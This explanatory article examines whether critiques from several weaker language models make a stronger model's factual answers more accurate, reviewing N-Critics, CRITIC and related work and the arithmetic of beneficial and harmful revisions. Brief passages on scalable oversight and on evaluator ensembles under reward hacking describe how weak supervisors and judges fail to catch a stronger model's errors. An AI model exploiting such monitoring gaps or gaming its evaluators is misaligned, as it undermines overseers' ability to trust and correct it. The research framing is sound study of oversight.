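# Whether critiques from several weaker language models make a stronger model's answers more accurate

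## How one model's answer is corrected by other models' critiques

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Its answers to factual questions sound equally fluent whether or not they are true. One way to catch false answers is to have another model write down what is wrong with them, then give that criticism to the first model so it can try again. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a core mechanism in many agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. A more ambitious version uses several critics, each weaker than the model it corrects. Most of the researchers who ran relevant experiments were studying a slightly different question from whether these critiques make the answers more accurate.

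### The loop, with one question as an example

The loop has three roles. The generator writes the first answer, the critic reads the question and the answer and says in words what is wrong, and the reviser rewrites the answer in the light of that. Yang and colleagues write it this way, with x for the question:

- first answer: y₀ = G(x)
- critique: f = C(x, y₀)
- revised answer: yᵣ = R(x, y₀, f)

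The reviser is usually the same model as the generator, given a different prompt. One pass of critique and revision is called a round. A critic is weaker if it would do worse than the generator at answering the question itself, usually because it is a smaller model. When there are several critics, the designer needs an aggregation rule to combine their critiques into one input for the reviser. The simplest rule is to include every critique, and a stricter one is to include only the points that a majority of critics make.

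*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. It also prints a wrong answer, a childhood friend called Milhouse Van Houten. Groening actually took the name from Richard Nixon's middle name. If three critics read the wrong answer, one might point out that it only repeats the character's full name, another might suggest Nixon, and the third might invent a schoolteacher of Groening's. The model revising the answer would see the question, the old answer and all three comments, but nothing would mark the second comment as the true one. The model might switch to Nixon, keep the friend or adopt the teacher.

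The loop then either stops or repeats. In Gou and colleagues' question-answering experiments, it ran for up to three rounds, stopping earlier if the answer was judged correct in the critique or stayed the same for two corrections in a row.

### Where the idea came from

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries. The critiques helped human readers find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and the larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries.

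A year later, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, gave all three roles to a single model without training it. They showed GPT-3.5, ChatGPT or GPT-4 a few worked examples of specific, actionable feedback, then had the model comment on and rewrite its own output for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, none of which involved recalling facts. Scores barely changed in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The problem was the feedback, since ChatGPT's response to 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source told the model that its current answer was wrong.

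Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in maths and code by hand. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% came from a reviser mishandling good advice. In a third of the successes, though, the feedback was partly wrong and the model repaired the output anyway. A smaller model, Vicuna-13B, could not run the loop at all. It did not reliably produce feedback in the required form, and even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its old output or invented a conversation. The second problem is with revising, so it leaves open how a small critic would do with a strong reviser.

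In CRITIC, the model still criticises its own answer, but it first consults an outside source, using a code interpreter for programs and Google for facts. For a factual question, it writes a search query and receives an extract of at most 400 characters from the top page. It then comments on whether its answer is plausible and true, and rewrites the answer.

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to do the task and revise its answers, and a model less than one two-hundredth of its size to write the critiques. The researchers trained only the critic, first to imitate example critiques and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for how close GPT-3's revised output came to the reference. On a task that involved putting lists of words in alphabetical order, GPT-3 alone sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly. With critiques from the model trained only by imitation, the figure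 fell to 38.9%, apparently because the training examples did not contain the kinds of mistake that GPT-3 makes. After reinforcement learning it reached 66.1%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than the 65.9% that GPT-3 achieved with the fixed instruction "Improve the answer."

Akyürek and colleagues used one critic but said their method could "accommodate an ensemble of feedback generators". Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues tried an ensemble later that year in *N-Critics* (2023).

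### Why anyone would use weaker critics

The usual reason for using small models as critics is cost. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) calculated that a panel of three small models cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 alone. Their panel graded answers rather than writing critiques. A critique loop saves less, because the strong model still has to read the comments and rewrite its answer in every round. Outsiders can also train a small critic, whereas they can access many of the strongest models only through text, so only the owners can retrain those models.

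The other reason is that people may one day have to supervise models stronger than any checker they trust. The checking would then fall to the people themselves and to weaker models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Experiments in which a weak model oversees a strong one let researchers study such supervision in advance. For instance, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use weaker models as stand-ins for human judges.

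Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak model should supervise a stronger one by critiquing its answers. A judge has to know which answer is correct, but a critic need not solve the problem or find every error. It only has to steer the revision in a direction that isn't misleading, for example by pointing out a missing condition or a boundary case to check. The strong model then revises the answer using its own knowledge. However, Jin and colleagues also found that misleading critiques can leave the strong model worse off than no critique at all.

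Critiquing may also get harder as the model being critiqued gets stronger. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write outputs that are harder to critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 work in which supervisors' success rate across four oversight games fell as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

### Checking from memory and checking against a document

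Jin and colleagues' argument applies best to tasks whose answers have steps, such as a proof or a travel plan, because a reader who could not have produced the answer may still notice a gap. It applies less well to closed-book questions, which are factual questions a model answers from memory with no document supplied, because a recalled fact has no steps to check. The Milhouse answer was an easy case because it repeated the character's own name, and a critic could object to that without knowing anything about Groening. Had the generator answered "his uncle", a critic would have needed to remember the correct fact to give a good reason to object, and weaker models usually know fewer facts.

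A critic that checks a text against a supplied document needs no knowledge beyond what the document contains. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a story summary that says Michael's father, Bill, betrays him. A critic that has the story can point out that Bill was not Michael's father. This checks faithfulness, meaning whether the document supports the text. A faithful text can still be false, because the document may be wrong.

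Gou and colleagues came close to isolating this difference. They had ChatGPT criticise and revise its answers to 500 questions from each of three sets of factual questions, once with the search tool and once without it, leaving the prompts unchanged. The scores are F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how far the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer.

| F1, ChatGPT | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
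|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Revised, critique from memory | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| Revised, critique with search results | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

The average gain was 2.3 points from memory and 7.7 with search. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained nothing from memory and 5.6 points with search. The critic here was the same model as the generator, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of weak critics. But if a critic of equal strength adds this little from memory, a weaker one has to bring knowledge that the generator lacks, or at least question the right part of the answer.

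Small models appear to judge answers much better when they are given the correct answer. Verga and colleagues asked models to grade answers with the reference answer supplied. On two of their three sets of factual questions, each of the three small models agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used too much background knowledge on a task that mostly required matching answers to the reference. A model's good result at checking answers against a document is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges answers to closed-book questions, where it has no text to consult.

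### How researchers score the loop

Two common scores for short answers are exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the answer has the same characters as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Richard Nixon" and the model writes "President Richard Nixon", exact match is 0, while P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8 (or 80 on the 100-point scale).

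Both scores are sometimes wrong. Verga and colleagues mention correct answers that lose credit because of a date format or a middle initial. When Gou and colleagues examined HotpotQA answers by hand, they traced 49% of the apparent errors left after revision to reference answers that were ambiguous, wrong or out of date. One of their examples of a successful correction is doubtful for a related reason. The question asks for a screenwriter of *Evolution* who co-wrote a film with Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni, and the loop changed "David Diamond" to "David Weissman", which is the reference answer. According to the search results that Gou and colleagues print, the two men wrote both films together, so the first answer seems to have been right as well.

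A single accuracy figure also hides what the revisions did. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, separate the two directions. The beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the harmful revision rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. In symbols, with t for the true answer, a₀ for the first answer and a_f for the final one:

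- beneficial revision rate = P(a_f = t | a₀ ≠ t)
- harmful revision rate = P(a_f ≠ t | a₀ = t)

In CRITIC's mathematics experiment, ChatGPT wrote programs for 1,319 school maths problems and got 956 right and 363 wrong. Revision corrected 117 of the wrong answers (a beneficial rate of 32.2%) and made 41 of the right ones wrong (a harmful rate of 4.3%), raising accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2%. The two rates are percentages of different groups, so even a low harmful rate can cancel the gain when most first answers are right.

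Two further rates describe the critic alone. Its detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags as wrong, and its false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags as wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that critics for computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates, because a critic that calls every answer correct has a detection rate of zero but is still accurate when most answers are right. On TriviaQA, Gou and colleagues found that calling every answer correct was right 86.4% of the time, while ChatGPT's assessment of its own answers was right 83.8% of the time.

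### Why several critics might do better than one

Several critics may work better than one if they make different mistakes, because the mistakes can then cancel. Suppose three critics each flag 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, with independent errors. If the reviser receives critiques only when at least two critics flag an answer, detection rises slightly, to 65%, and false alarms fall by half, to 10%. If it receives every critique, it gets at least one objection to 94% of the wrong answers, but also to 49% of the right ones. Passing on every critique therefore helps only if the reviser can tell sound objections from unsound ones.

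Verga and colleagues drew their three graders from different model families because models tend to favour their own outputs. On one question set, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less from model to model (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than it did for any single grader. The gap varied most for GPT-3.5, at 6.1 points. This is encouraging, but the graders were given the reference answer. The example above also assumes too much independence between critics. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports strongly correlated errors within juries of language models, so several critics may agree on the same false claim.

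## The first experiment with an ensemble of critics

Mousavi and colleagues were the first to try correcting one model with several critics on factual questions. They presented their method, N-Critics, in 2023 at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the same work appeared at a second workshop that year as *Enhancing Large Language Models with Ensemble of Critics*. They wanted language models to produce less toxic text and fewer false statements, and compared their method to the way people reflect on their own work and also ask others about it.

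The paper has a factual test and a toxicity test. The factual test is still the closest published experiment on whether several weaker critics make a stronger model more accurate. It doesn't answer that question, because the critics reported in its table were as large as the model they corrected.

### The algorithm and its worked example

N-Critics runs the usual loop with several critics, C₁ to Cₙ, instead of one, and the generator G revises its own answers. In each round, every critic writes a critique fₖ = Cₖ(x, yₜ) of the current answer yₜ to the question x. The generator can be one of the critics. It then uses the critiques to write a new answer, yₜ₊₁ = G(x, yₜ, f₁, …, fₙ). The factual test allowed at most three rounds.

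None of the models needs training for this, so a user can swap critics in and out. If the generator is its own only critic, the procedure is the same as the self-criticism that Madaan and colleagues had tested a few months earlier.

The example prompt in the paper asks about the advertisement with the slogan "hello boys", and one of the critics supplies the answer, "Wonderbra". This gives the generator a fact, so it only has to recognise the right answer, which is usually easier than recalling it. If a critic only objects that an answer names a person when the question asks for a product, the generator still has to recall the product itself.

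The difference matters for weak critics because Jin and colleagues' argument for them, that a critic need not be able to solve the problem itself, applies only to critics that find faults. A critic that supplies the answer has to know the fact. If most of the benefit comes from supplied answers, the critiques may be unnecessary. To test this, the experimenters could put the same question to a second model, give its answer to the generator without comment, and let the generator choose between the two answers. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of any improvement comes from criticism and how much from combining two models' knowledge.

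### The factual test

The generator was Llama-70b, one of Meta's openly available models. The critics were WizardLM-70b and Llama-70b itself. Mousavi and colleagues took 400 questions from each of the three sets that Gou and colleagues had used. TriviaQA contains quiz questions. AmbigNQ contains real search queries, with several accepted answers where the query is ambiguous. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining two or more facts, such as the one about the screenwriter of *Evolution*. The table gives exact match in per cent.

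| Llama-70b, N-Critics test | TriviaQA | AmbigNQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 73.15 | 48.79 | 41.75 |
| After critique and revision | 78.02 | 50.93 | 43.13 |
| Change | +4.87 | +2.14 | +1.38 |

Accuracy rose on all three sets, but unevenly. The net gain in correct answers equalled 18% of the initially wrong answers on TriviaQA, 4% on AmbigNQ and 2% on HotpotQA. Llama-70b's first answers were most accurate on TriviaQA. A plausible explanation is that a critic can supply a missing fact without looking anything up only if large models tend to have learned that fact, and many quiz questions ask about such facts.

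On 400 questions, the gains amount to about 19 more right answers on TriviaQA, nine on AmbigNQ and five or six on HotpotQA. Whether these gains could be luck depends on how many right answers the revisions made wrong, since a net gain of nine could be nine corrections and no losses, or 49 corrections and 40 losses. At the usual 5% level, the TriviaQA gain is statistically significant if revision made no more than about 30 of the roughly 290 right answers wrong. The AmbigNQ gain is significant only if that number was four or fewer, and the HotpotQA gain only if it was zero. Together, the three sets make it likely that the method helped somewhat, though most of that evidence comes from TriviaQA.

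With 400 questions, every score should be a multiple of 0.25%, but five of the six are not. A score of 73.15%, for example, would mean 292.6 right answers. Perhaps the scores are averages over several runs, or some questions were dropped. Either would change the sampling error a little, but hardly enough to distinguish the two smaller gains from chance.

On TriviaQA, Mousavi and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of critics, from none to two. Two critics are too few to learn much about ensembles. When they disagree, neither is in the majority, so the experiment can't show whether agreement among critics is a useful signal. The two critics are also different models. If the pair does better than one of them alone, the cause could be the extra critique, or it could be that the added model is better at trivia.

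### The critics were not small

WizardLM-70b is the same size as the generator, and its makers built it by training Llama 2 further to follow complex instructions. The two critics in the factual test were therefore the generator itself and a model that had started with the same learned facts. Neither is weaker in the sense that matters here, and using them doesn't save money, since every critique costs about as much as an answer.

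Mousavi and colleagues also tried smaller critics, Koala-13b and Vicuna-13b, two chatbots with less than a fifth of the generator's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They say that critiques from these models did not help or even lowered the quality of the answers. The main text gives no table for this result, and a reader can't tell how many questions it is based on, how large the drop was, or whether the small critics worked alone, together or alongside a large one. It is still the paper's only direct report on whether weaker critics help a stronger model.

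The remark is believable, because models of that size know far fewer facts. Gou and colleagues later repeated their own experiments with Llama 2 in three sizes. When answering TriviaQA questions directly, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 55.0% and the 70-billion-parameter version 73.0%. The large model was therefore right and the small one wrong on at least 18% of the questions, which is about a quarter of those the large model got right. A critic of the smaller size that argued for its own answer whenever it disagreed would dispute at least that share of the large model's right answers. Its usefulness would depend on how often it was right where the large model was wrong, which can't be calculated from the two scores.

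A critic might still recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, which appeared in the same month as N-Critics. They collected about 3,000 answers to problems in maths, code and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each critic wrote an analysis of an answer and then judged it correct or incorrect. On TruthfulQA and maths, small and medium-sized models did about as well as random guessing. Luo and colleagues had deliberately made the test hard by picking convincing wrong answers and questions on which models were split between a right and a wrong answer, so ordinary errors would be easier to spot. But they also found that models judged answers least accurately on the questions they were most uncertain about, which are the ones where a generator most needs help.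 *CriticBench* (2024) reports that critics begin to beat random guessing at around 13 billion parameters, the size of Koala-13b and Vicuna-13b.

The critics' age, as well as their size, may help explain the result, since Koala came from the first generation of Llama and the generator from the second. A 13b model from 2026 would be a much better critic than either, but it would also be paired with a much stronger generator, so the 2023 result doesn't show how such a pair would perform.

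### Why small critics worked on toxicity

In the toxicity test, critics with 13 billion parameters reduced the toxicity of the generator's text, and the gains levelled off after four critics. The same method, with critics of the same size, apparently failed on the other problem.

An insult is visible in the text, and a critic needs only a general sense of what people find offensive to recognize it. Even a small model picks up that sense from its training data. But when a model recalls a false fact, usually nothing in the text shows that it is false.

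A less obvious difference is that a critic's false alarms do more harm when the score measures accuracy than when it measures toxicity. If a critic wrongly calls a harmless sentence offensive, the generator rewrites it into another harmless sentence and the toxicity score barely changes. But if a critic wrongly rejects a correct answer, the generator may replace it with a wrong one, which lowers the accuracy score.

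This would also explain why adding critics helped only up to a point. If a fourth critic joined the three independent ones imagined earlier, the share of bad outputs caught would rise only from 94% to 97%, leaving very little for a fifth to catch. The share of good outputs that draw an objection would rise from 49% to 59%, which leads to some needless rewriting when the task is reducing toxicity but would put more than half of the right answers in doubt on factual questions.

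Toxicity is hard for some models to judge. Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT continue 1,000 prompts, 25 times each, and recorded the toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.325. It fell to 0.173 when Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, supplied the criticism, but rose slightly, to 0.339, when ChatGPT scored its own text instead. The test is strict, because one bad continuation out of 25 spoils the result for a prompt. A critic that underrates a text's toxicity also gives the reviser little reason to change it. Other models may catch what the model that wrote the text misses. Still, the two results together suggest that the 13b critics succeeded partly because there were several of them and because they were not judging their own text.

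### What the improvement should be compared with

With two critics and three rounds, each question takes ten model calls: one for the first answer, then two critiques and a revision in every round. N-Critics has no baseline that uses the same amount of computation more simply, such as sampling ten answers from Llama-70b and keeping the most common one. The gain over a single answer could partly come from the extra computation.

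The later experiments by Gou and colleagues include such a baseline for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Mousavi and colleagues must also have used Llama 2, since the first generation of Llama had no model of that size. The scores are again exact-match percentages.

| Llama 2 70B, Gou and colleagues | TriviaQA | AmbigNQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.0 | 49.0 | 31.5 |
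| Answer after step-by-step reasoning | 69.5 | 54.0 | 29.5 |
| Most common of several reasoned answers | 68.0 | 51.5 | 36.0 |
| Reasoned answer, self-critique from memory | 68.5 | 50.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoned answer, self-critique with search | 71.0 | 63.0 | 36.5 |

On TriviaQA, taking the most common answer lowered the score slightly, so extra computation alone probably doesn't account for the 4.87 points that N-Critics gained there. On HotpotQA, taking the most common answer added 6.5 points, several times the gain from the two critics. On AmbigNQ, asking the model to reason before answering raised the score to 54.0%, above the 50.93% that N-Critics reached after all its rounds. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different questions and prompts, and their scores for direct answers on HotpotQA differed by ten points, but it shows that simple alternatives could match two of the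 three gains.

The results for self-critique from memory are more favourable to ensembles. When the largest Llama 2 model criticised its own reasoned answers, it lost 4 points on AmbigNQ and 1 on TriviaQA, and gained 1.5 on HotpotQA. Across three model sizes and three sets of questions, self-critique lowered the score five times, left it unchanged twice and raised it twice, by at most 1.5 points. If Llama gets so little from its own criticism, much of the improvement in N-Critics may have come from WizardLM, though differences in prompting could also explain the improvement.

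Search added 9 points over the reasoned answers on AmbigNQ and 7 on HotpotQA but only 1.5 on TriviaQA, almost the opposite of the pattern for N-Critics. This fits the idea that critics working from memory help with well-known facts but little with obscure ones.

The comparison with rival methods in N-Critics is weaker still. According to its text, N-Critics has the best F1 on all three sets of questions, but in its table Gou and colleagues' method scores 64.9 on AmbigNQ and N-Critics scores 62.54. The 64.9 is also from a different base model, text-davinci-003, for which Gou and colleagues had already published it. When they later ran their method on Llama 2 70B, it scored 74.1, more than 11 points above N-Critics. Their method could search the web, an advantage unrelated to the number of critics. Because the table mixes base models, it can't show which way of criticising is better. The only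 figures in N-Critics that bear on that question are the ones before and after revision.

### Later tests

By December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of N-Critics, or any experiment in which several clearly weaker critics correct a stronger model's closed-book answers. In later work, Jin and colleagues had weak critics help stronger models with reasoning and alignment tasks, and Yang and colleagues used one critic at a time and varied its size, on tasks such as planning meetings.

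The nearest thing to a successor is the system in *EdgeJury* (Kumar, 2026), where small models review one another's answers without a search tool. It uses two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with different instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. All four answer the question. In a single round of review, each model then reads the answers without being told which model wrote which, rates them from 1 to 10 for accuracy, insight and clarity, and lists specific problems, such as a claim that is probably false or a missing exception. It can also mark passages worth keeping. An 8-billion-parameter Llama then reads the question, the four answers and a summary of the reviews, and writes the final answer.

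On the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, the full system answered 76.2% correctly, against 62.8% for a single 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the step in which the models reviewed one another's answers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, so that step accounted for a little over half of the gain. The rest came from having four answers to draw on.

That is a larger effect than anything in N-Critics, and it came from small models with nothing to consult. But it doesn't test weak critics, because only one of the four reviewers, the 3-billion-parameter Llama, was clearly smaller than the model that wrote the final answer. Two were that same model, and the other was nearly as large. The final writer also saw four candidate answers, so the right one was often already there and the reviews may mainly have helped it choose. The reviews contained ratings as well as written objections, so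 the 7.6 points could have come from the ratings. The question format also helped, because a reviewer only had to recognise the true option in a list. Kumar notes that the system's last step, which labels claims by how far the four models agree on them, misses any misconception that all four share, a limit that applies to any such panel.

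## When revision gains outweigh losses: the arithmetic

Mousavi and colleagues reported only the net effect of corrections and losses. The balance depends on the generator's initial accuracy, so critics that help one model can harm a more accurate one.

### Accuracy after one round

Let a be the generator's initial accuracy, B the beneficial revision rate and H the harmful revision rate. After one round, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

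accuracy after revision = a(1 − H) + (1 − a)B

The change is therefore (1 − a)B − aH, which is positive only if

B/H > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right first answers for every wrong one. It is 4 at an accuracy of 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 95%, revision lowers accuracy if it makes more than 1/19 (about 5.3%) of the right answers wrong, even if it fixes every error. Reitich also reanalyses a published test in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 maths problems at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. The net loss of eight means that the revisions broke at least eight right answers, and at most 17, since there were only nine wrong answers to fix.

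The formula follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any critics, but researchers have to measure B and H. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked models to reconsider their own answers and counted the changes in both directions. The first three rows below come from that work. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The last two rows come from Reitich, who had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions.

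| Revising model and task | a | B | H | B/H | B/H needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 1.5 | 5.2 | −16.4 |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 13.9 | 0.5 | +50.6 |

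The two Llama-3.1 models fixed the same share of their errors, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it had many more right answers to begin with. Olmo gained on BoolQ while fixing fewer errors than Llama did, because it left right answers alone. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, found something similar when models revised their own answers. Only models with a harmful rate below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy.

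The fourth row is the closest case to a weak critic. Mistral was much worse at these problems than Llama 3.2, and after seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong. However, Llama was given worked solutions rather than critiques, and nobody asked it to look for mistakes in them. Solving the inequality for a shows that revision helps only if initial accuracy is below B/(B + H), which is 59% for these rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would settle at that value wherever it began.

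I would be wary of the large gain in the third row.

A score of 17.4% is far below what Llama-3.1-8B usually gets on GSM8K, so the first prompt may have cut its reasoning short, or the scoring program may have failed to read many of its answers. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) shows how such failures distort both rates. If the program finds no answer in the first output, it marks the question wrong, and a readable second output then counts as a correction even if the model reached the same answer both times. Forcing every output into a readable form closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect on questions where both answers were readable.

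The value of b may also fall as a rises, as *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests. It attributes 62% of GPT-3.5's errors to calculation slips, which are easy to fix on a second look, but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Factual errors may follow a similar pattern, since the questions that a strong generator gets wrong tend to concern obscure facts, which a weaker critic is even less likely to know.

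### Separating the critic from the reviser

A critic changes an answer only through the reviser, so each rate has two parts:

- B = detection rate × fix rate
- H = false alarm rate × abandonment rate

The fix rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that the reviser makes right. The abandonment rate is the share of flagged right answers that the reviser gives up for a wrong one. Both equations assume that an answer stays as it is when no critic flags it. Revision then helps only if

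detection rate / false alarm rate > a/(1 − a) × abandonment rate / fix rate

Chen and colleagues derive this condition for a model that revises only when its confidence is low, but it applies equally to outside critics.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked the same equations against measurements. Their critic was a program that compared a model's claims with chemistry databases. At first, 22% of the molecular formulas were wrong. The program caught 82% of these errors, and the models fixed 97% of the ones it caught. If we ignore false alarms, these figures predict a remaining error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%. The observed rate was 4%.

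The condition also shows why a better generator needs better critics. As the generator's accuracy a rises, the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate has to rise too, to keep the critics' precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) at the break-even level. Suppose the reviser fixes 40% of flagged errors and abandons 30% of wrongly flagged answers. Revision then breaks even when 3/7 of the flags, about 43%, are justified, however accurate the generator is. A critic with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20% reaches that precision when the generator is 80% accurate. At 90% accuracy, the same critic's precision drops to 25%, because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to flag by mistake. Precision can fall much further in citation checking. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of citations are bad, about one flag in six is justified for the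 most precise model it covers, and only one in 35 to 39 for open models with many false alarms.

### Any objection or a majority: a constructed example

In this invented example, a generator answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each of three critics flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the critics make their mistakes independently. One critic alone flags 120 of the 200 wrong answers, and the reviser fixes 48 of them. That critic also flags 160 of the 800 right answers, and the reviser changes 48 of those to wrong answers, so accuracy stays at 80%.

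With three critics, the outcome depends on how many must object before the reviser acts. At the rates in the earlier example, at least one critic objects to 94% of wrong answers and 49% of right ones, and at least two object to 65% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Rule | Fixed, from 80% | Broken, from 80% | New accuracy | Fixed, from 90% | Broken, from 90% | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
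| One critic | 48 | 48 | 80.0% | 24 | 54 | 87.0% |
| Any of three objects | 75 | 117 | 75.8% | 37 | 132 | 80.6% |
| Majority objects | 52 | 25 | 82.7% | 26 | 28 | 89.8% |
| All three object | 17 | 2 | 81.5% | 9 | 2 | 90.6% |

Revising whenever any critic objects fixes the most errors but also breaks the most right answers. Revising only when a majority objects fixes barely more errors than using a single critic, and its gain comes almost entirely from breaking fewer right answers. That gain disappears once the generator's accuracy reaches about 89%. Revising only when all the critics object still helps at 90%, but it adds only six or seven right answers per thousand questions.

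*HALLMARK* checked citations using databases as the voters. Its false alarm rate was about 15 times as high when one failed lookup was enough to flag a citation as when consensus was required. A database that lacks a record can make a genuine citation look false, and a weak critic may similarly object to a true answer because it has not encountered that answer before.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, compared the rules on reasoning problems. They had each model check its own solution nine times per round, and averaged the results over models and problem sets.

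| Rule | Detection | False alarms | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 68.3% | 33.1% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine objects | 94.6% | 69.1% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Majority objects | 70.2% | 30.1% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine object | 34.7% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Under every rule, the share of right answers that revision made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed. At these rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 37%.

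Sometimes, however, a threshold below a majority works better. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a panel of 14 models that approved outputs too readily. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the bad outputs, while a rule that let a minority veto an output caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the good ones. A lower threshold also does better in the constructed example if each critic catches 30% of errors and flags only 3% of right answers. Acting on any objection then fixes 53 answers and breaks 21, whereas requiring a majority fixes 17 and breaks about one. Designers therefore need to measure how often critics catch errors and how often they flag right answers before choosing a rule.

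### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* applies the theorem to a majority vote between two options, where the votes are independent and each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, larger groups are right more often, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow. At p = 60%, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three voters and 73.3% with nine.

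Suppose two voters join a panel with an odd number of members. They can change the outcome only if the majority led by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. The ratio of changes from wrong to right to changes from right to wrong is p to 1 − p, where p is each voter's chance of being right. Each added pair therefore makes the majority more accurate if p is above one half and less accurate if p is below it. When voters are right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three members and 26.7% with nine.

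The competence condition applies to critics separately on wrong and right answers, so their detection rate must exceed 50% and their false alarm rate must stay below 50%. A critic can fail this condition despite good overall accuracy. For example, when the generator is 80% accurate, a critic that catches 40% of errors and flags 20% of right answers judges 72% of answers correctly, but a majority vote of nine such critics catches only 27% of the errors. With enough of these critics, the majority flags almost nothing. Critics that flag 60% of right answers do more damage. In the constructed example, one such critic would break 144 right answers, and a majority vote of nine would break 176.

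Adding critics improves only the flagging. With enough independent critics like the original, a majority would flag all 200 wrong answers and no right ones, but the reviser would still fix only 40% of the wrong answers, so accuracy could not rise above 88%.

The independence condition matters just as much. If three critics always make the same mistakes, they always vote the same way, so every rule gives the same result as one critic, with 48 answers fixed and 48 broken. If they vote identically on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the net gain from majority voting falls from 27 answers to 13. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 1, the formula gives one vote for any n. They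 also prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

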